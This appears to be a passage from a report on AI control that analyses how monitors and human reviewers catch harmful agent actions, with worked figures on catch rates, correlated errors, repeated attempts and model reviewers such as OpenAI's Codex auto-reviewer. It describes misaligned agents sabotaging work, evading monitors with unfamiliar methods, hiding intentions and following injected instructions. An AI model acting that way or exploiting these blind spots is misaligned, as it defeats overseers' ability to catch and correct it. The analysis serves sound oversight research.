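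A pilot can fail to show that review capacity will fall short. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) describes an invented refund system whose staff can review 600 cases a day and catch 85% of the bad ones they see. A pilot with 300 cases a day catches 85% of all bad cases because staff can review every case. At 1,644 cases a day, staff can review only a random 36%, and the share caught falls to 31%.

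The order in which reviewers open flags, which Srivastava's example assumes is random, can matter more than how many they open. Suppose B's two reviewers faced A's 10,009 flags, had time for 1,007, and upheld 80% of the harmful ones they opened. If they picked flags at random, they would catch fewer than one of the ten harmful actions. If they started with the highest scores, they would read exactly the flags that setting B produces and catch 5.6. Running the monitor at A therefore does no harm if reviewers sort the queue by score and stop where B's queue would have ended.

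Pistillo and colleagues estimate that Anthropic flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50 of them. Since only one flagged transcript in 2,000 reaches a person, the system's safety depends largely on how well software chooses which ones do. They also consider an incident that produces 5,000 flags at once. Reviewing these at 50 a week would take about two years, although a company could presumably speed up in an emergency. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends capping each reviewer's load and, when the queue exceeds the cap, slowing the agents down, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers.

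A system's accuracy is a poor guide to how many reviewers it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39% of one system's work and 30% of the other's.

A correct verdict can come too late to prevent harm. In the OpenAI incident that the monitor flagged within 15 minutes, a person began the review three minutes later, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. A faster monitor would have saved very little of that time. Srivastava doesn't count an audit as prevention if it happens after a payment has gone out, and counts any recovered money separately. The same distinction between prevention and recovery applies to agents. Restoring deleted branches from the server repairs the damage, but nobody can take back a password that an agent has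 already sent to a stranger.

### Where multiplication misleads

Multiplying the monitor's recall by the reviewers' recall gives the system's true catch rate only if the reviewers' recall was measured on harmful actions that the monitor flagged. Suppose a company tests its reviewers on blatant cases placed straight into the queue, and they uphold 95% of them. Multiplying that by B's monitor recall gives a catch rate of 67%, but the true rate is 56%.

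The company can easily make the same mistake when it changes the monitor's threshold. The seven harmful actions flagged under B are the ones with the highest monitor scores. The two that only A flags have lower scores, perhaps because the damage looks like ordinary work, which may also make them harder for reviewers to recognize. If reviewers uphold 80% of the seven but only 40% of the other two, A catches 6.4 harmful actions instead of the 7.2 that multiplication predicts, even if the longer queue has no effect on reviewers. A would still catch 0.8 more harmful actions than B, but it would require 750 more hours of reading.

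Srivastava credits the second stage of a two-stage control only if someone has tested it on the attempts that the first stage leaves to it. A rate measured on all attempts does not count. By the same logic, a company that changes its monitor should measure its reviewers' recall again.

An average can also hide a class of failures. Suppose half of all harmful actions are blatant and half are subtle. The monitor flags 95% of the blatant actions and 45% of the subtle ones, and reviewers uphold 95% of the blatant flags and 65% of the subtle ones. The system catches about 60% of harmful actions overall. That is slightly better than the 56% you get by averaging each pair of rates and multiplying the results (70% × 80%), because the monitor mostly sends reviewers cases that are easy to judge. But the system catches 90% of the blatant actions and only 29% of the subtle ones, and the 29% should matter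 most to a company that fears deliberate sabotage.

Some calculations multiply the miss rates instead, which makes the result look far better. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) pairs a person who is right 80% of the time with an AI that is right 60% of the time. If a hazard gets through only when both miss it, the failure rate is 20% × 40%, or 8%. This calculation applies to a workplace where the person checks everything and the AI provides a second look. In a review queue, the person sees only what the monitor flags, so the same two figures give a catch rate of 60% × 80%, or 48%, and a failure rate of 52%.

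Even the 8% requires the person and the AI to make their mistakes independently. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) makes a similar assumption and describes it as an idealised setting in which neither has access to the other's output. A reviewer who has seen the monitor's score doesn't meet that condition. When mistakes overlap, the share missed by both depends on the two miss rates, m₁ and m₂, and the correlation ρ between the misses. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general form of the formula used earlier for two reviewers:

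share missed by both = m₁ × m₂ + ρ × √(m₁ × (1 − m₁) × m₂ × (1 − m₂))

With a correlation of 0.5, the failure rate rises from 8% to about 18%. Correlation like this is common even among people who never meet. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict.

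### Repeated attempts

Setting A's 45% catch rate looks less worrying if a misaligned agent has to act several times to do serious harm. If the company has an independent 45% chance of catching each of three attempts, it has an 83% chance (1 − 0.55³) of catching at least one.

Attempts by the same agent are unlikely to be independent, though. Suppose half of misaligned agents use familiar methods, and the monitor and reviewers together catch 90% of their attempts. The other half stick to an unfamiliar method and are never caught. The catch rate for a single attempt is still 45%. Over three attempts, the chance of catching an agent at least once rises only to 50%, compared with 83% if the attempts were independent, and thirty attempts would add almost nothing more.

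*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) reports a milder example of such clustering. If flags had been independent, a nominal flag rate of 5% per call would have produced at least one flag in 69% of an agent's episodes. The actual figure was 59%, because several flags often fell in the same episode.

Catching an agent eventually doesn't undo the harm it has already done. If each attempt has a 45% chance of being caught, an agent that keeps trying gets away with an average of 1.2 attempts before the first catch, even if the attempts are independent. That may be tolerable when the agent is wasting computing time. But if it is publishing a secret that nobody can retract, it needs to succeed only once, so the company should plan around the 45% chance of catching each attempt rather than the 83% chance of catching at least one of several.

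Running many agents on the same model does help the company in one way, because catching one misbehaving gives staff a reason to examine the others. But somebody has to make that connection, and nobody at OpenAI did before the Hugging Face break-in.

### What published models assume about reviewers

Many mathematical models of human review leave out reviewers' mistakes. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) assumes that reviewers are always correct, to keep the effects of the other variables clear. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption, though its method otherwise suits monitoring quite well.

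In a method from Gibbs and colleagues, an AI system makes a stream of decisions, each with a confidence score. A person checks every decision that scores below a threshold and a small random share of the rest. An error found in a random check suggests that the threshold is too low, so the method raises it sharply and the person checks more decisions. An error found below the threshold lowers it slightly. If the aim is to leave no more than 10% of errors unchecked, and the person randomly checks 5% of the high-scoring decisions, each rise is 170 times as large as each fall. Gibbs and colleagues prove that the unchecked share of errors settles at the target when errors keep occurring at a steady rate. This holds however bad the confidence scores are, though the person has to check more decisions when the scores are bad.

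The guarantee counts an error as corrected once a person has looked at it. If 10% of errors go unchecked and reviewers miss a random 20% of the errors they check, another 18% get past them, so 28% survive. If reviewers miss half, 55% survive. The method also adjusts its threshold using the errors that reviewers find. If they tend to miss errors with high confidence scores, the threshold won't rise when it should, and more than 10% of errors will go unchecked.

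The guarantee is even weaker when harmful actions are rare. Randomly checking 5% of a million weekly actions would take more than 4,000 hours a week. If the company could check only 0.1%, and 10 actions a week were harmful, it would take about two years for the proof to rule out even the worst possible result. Gibbs and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest limiting unchecked errors as a share of all decisions instead. That suits systems that make frequent small mistakes, but when only 0.001% of actions are harmful, a company could meet almost any such target without reviewing anything.

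*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) does allow for imperfect reviewers, in a method for estimating how often an AI's answers are right. Applied to flags, its correction is:

true share of harmful flags = (share upheld − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

Under setting B, reviewers with 80% recall and a 20% false positive rate would uphold about 20.4% of flags, and the formula would correctly give 0.7%. But if their real false positive rate were 20.5% and the company believed it was 20%, the formula would give 1.5%, more than twice the true figure. Few companies could measure a false positive rate that precisely, so the correction helps little when harm is this rare.

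A simulation of American food benefits varies reviewers' success directly. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, considers a law that will make states pay part of the cost of benefits if their payment error rate is 6% or more. Of the 49 jurisdictions studied (48 states and the District of Columbia), 27 were at or above that level. The simulation imagines an AI that flags 80% of the errors it is able to detect in a case file, and staff who successfully correct 80% of the flagged errors before any money goes out. Chohlas-Wood then changes one of these rates at a time and counts how many of the 27 jurisdictions get below 6%:

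| | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI flags only, changing human correction | 17 | 19 | 21 |
| AI flags only, changing AI detection | 17 | 19 | 21 |
| Combined review, changing human correction | 24 | 26 | 27 |
| Combined review, changing AI detection | 25 | 26 | 27 |

When staff check only AI flags, equal changes in human correction and AI detection have the same effect on the count, because the formula multiplies the two rates and both start at 80%. In the combined version, staff also search cases that the AI did not flag, starting with the riskiest. Weak human correction then does slightly more damage than weak AI detection, because staff may still find an error that the AI missed but never return to a flagged case after failing to correct it. The difference is only one jurisdiction, but the reason applies to AI monitoring too. A random sample may later catch a harmful action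 that was never flagged, but often no one rechecks a flag that a reviewer has dismissed.

The kinds of error that the AI could detect mattered more than either rate. With flags only, changing those kinds raised the number of successful jurisdictions from 14 to 27, while perfect reviewers raised it only to 21. Chohlas-Wood assumed all these rates and treated human and AI mistakes as independent, so the simulation can't show the effect of shared blind spots. Payment errors are also far more common than sabotage, and the counts don't measure how many harmful agent actions a company would catch.

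### Replacing reviewers with models

If reviewers are the weaker stage, a company could replace some of them with a stronger model. Suppose a model upholds 70% of harmful flags and 5% of harmless ones, however long the queue is. If it read all of setting A's flags, the system catch rate would be 63%, compared with 56% for people under B. The model would also uphold about 500 harmless flags, compared with about 200 under B, so investigators would have more work.

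Using the same model to filter flags before human reviewers see them would be less effective. If the reviewers upheld 80% of the harmful flags it passed on, the catch rate would be only 50%. They would need to uphold 89% to match B, which they might manage with a queue of only about 500 flags.

OpenAI has already replaced some human approvals. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate model that decides whether Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may act outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it normally works. In a typical sample of 10,000 actions, 720 would have required a user's approval. The reviewing model approved 713 and denied seven. In four of the seven cases Codex found a safer way to continue, so only three actions interrupted a person.

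The human approvals the model replaced were a weak safeguard. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had given blanket permission to any command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything an agent might do. On artificial test cases, the model denied 90% of actions in which an agent overreached while trying to help. This is encouraging evidence for replacing a busy user who wants the task finished, but it doesn't show that the model would outperform a dedicated reviewer with time to investigate.

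Models are also much easier to test. A human reviewer needs months to judge enough planted cases, while a company can run thousands through a model in a day and repeat the test after every change.

The main argument against replacement is that a model reviewer may share the errors of the other models in the system. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, to choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. By the usual statistical formula, the three judges provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

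Using models from different developers doesn't reliably prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Hossain and colleagues tested newer models and found about as much correlation across developers as within one. Gorbett and colleagues paired 15 openly available models that judged whether claims were true. In one version of the test, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another version, that share rose slightly. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that using a cheap judge first and a stronger one for doubtful cases also gained little, because both kinds of judge were wrong on the same cases.

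These studies compare judges with one another, but for AI monitoring it matters more whether the reviewing model overlooks the mistakes that the agent tends to make. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models rate their own actions as safer when they judge them later in the same conversation. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve a code change in which it had followed malicious instructions hidden in the files. The bias was much weaker when the model judged the action in a fresh conversation, even when it was told who had written it. A separate reviewing model like OpenAI's should therefore avoid most of this bias, but it could still share gaps in knowledge with the agent. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer isn't a defence against a model that strategically hides its intentions.

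Ghanem suggests measuring the overlap by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the agent's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws from other sources. If a reviewing model misses 30% of the agent's flaws and 15% of the others, the ratio is two, and tests that use flaws from other sources will make it look twice as safe as it is. The company could calculate the same ratio for its human reviewers. Ghanem accepts that people share blind spots too, and argues only that theirs should overlap less with an AI's than another AI's would. This is plausible, provided people judge before they see the machine's verdict.

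Somebody also has to check the new reviewer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that if the checker is another model, it needs checking too, and that the chain of checks ends with a person because people remain accountable. Better models reduce the number of people a company needs, but they may also make that last human check harder because of the prevalence effect.

Random human checks can reveal how often the models are wrong. In simulations for *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026), every AI judge failed on the same 8% or so of items. The estimates remained valid because they relied on human checks of randomly chosen items. But the method treats the human answers as correct, so it would not reveal errors that people and models share.

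For routine flags about reversible actions, a tested model is probably a better reviewer than a person with 30 seconds per flag. People should still review the most serious flags themselves and reread some of the model's dismissals. How many they should reread depends on how often they catch what the model missed. In the example, the model would dismiss 2.7 harmful flags a week under setting A. Reviewers who caught half of those would add up to 13 or 14 points to the system catch rate, while reviewers who caught one in ten would add less than three. Rereading all of the roughly 9,500 dismissals would take about 790 hours. Before hiring anyone to do that, the company should therefore give planted cases to both the model and its reviewers and count how many of the model's misses the reviewers catch.
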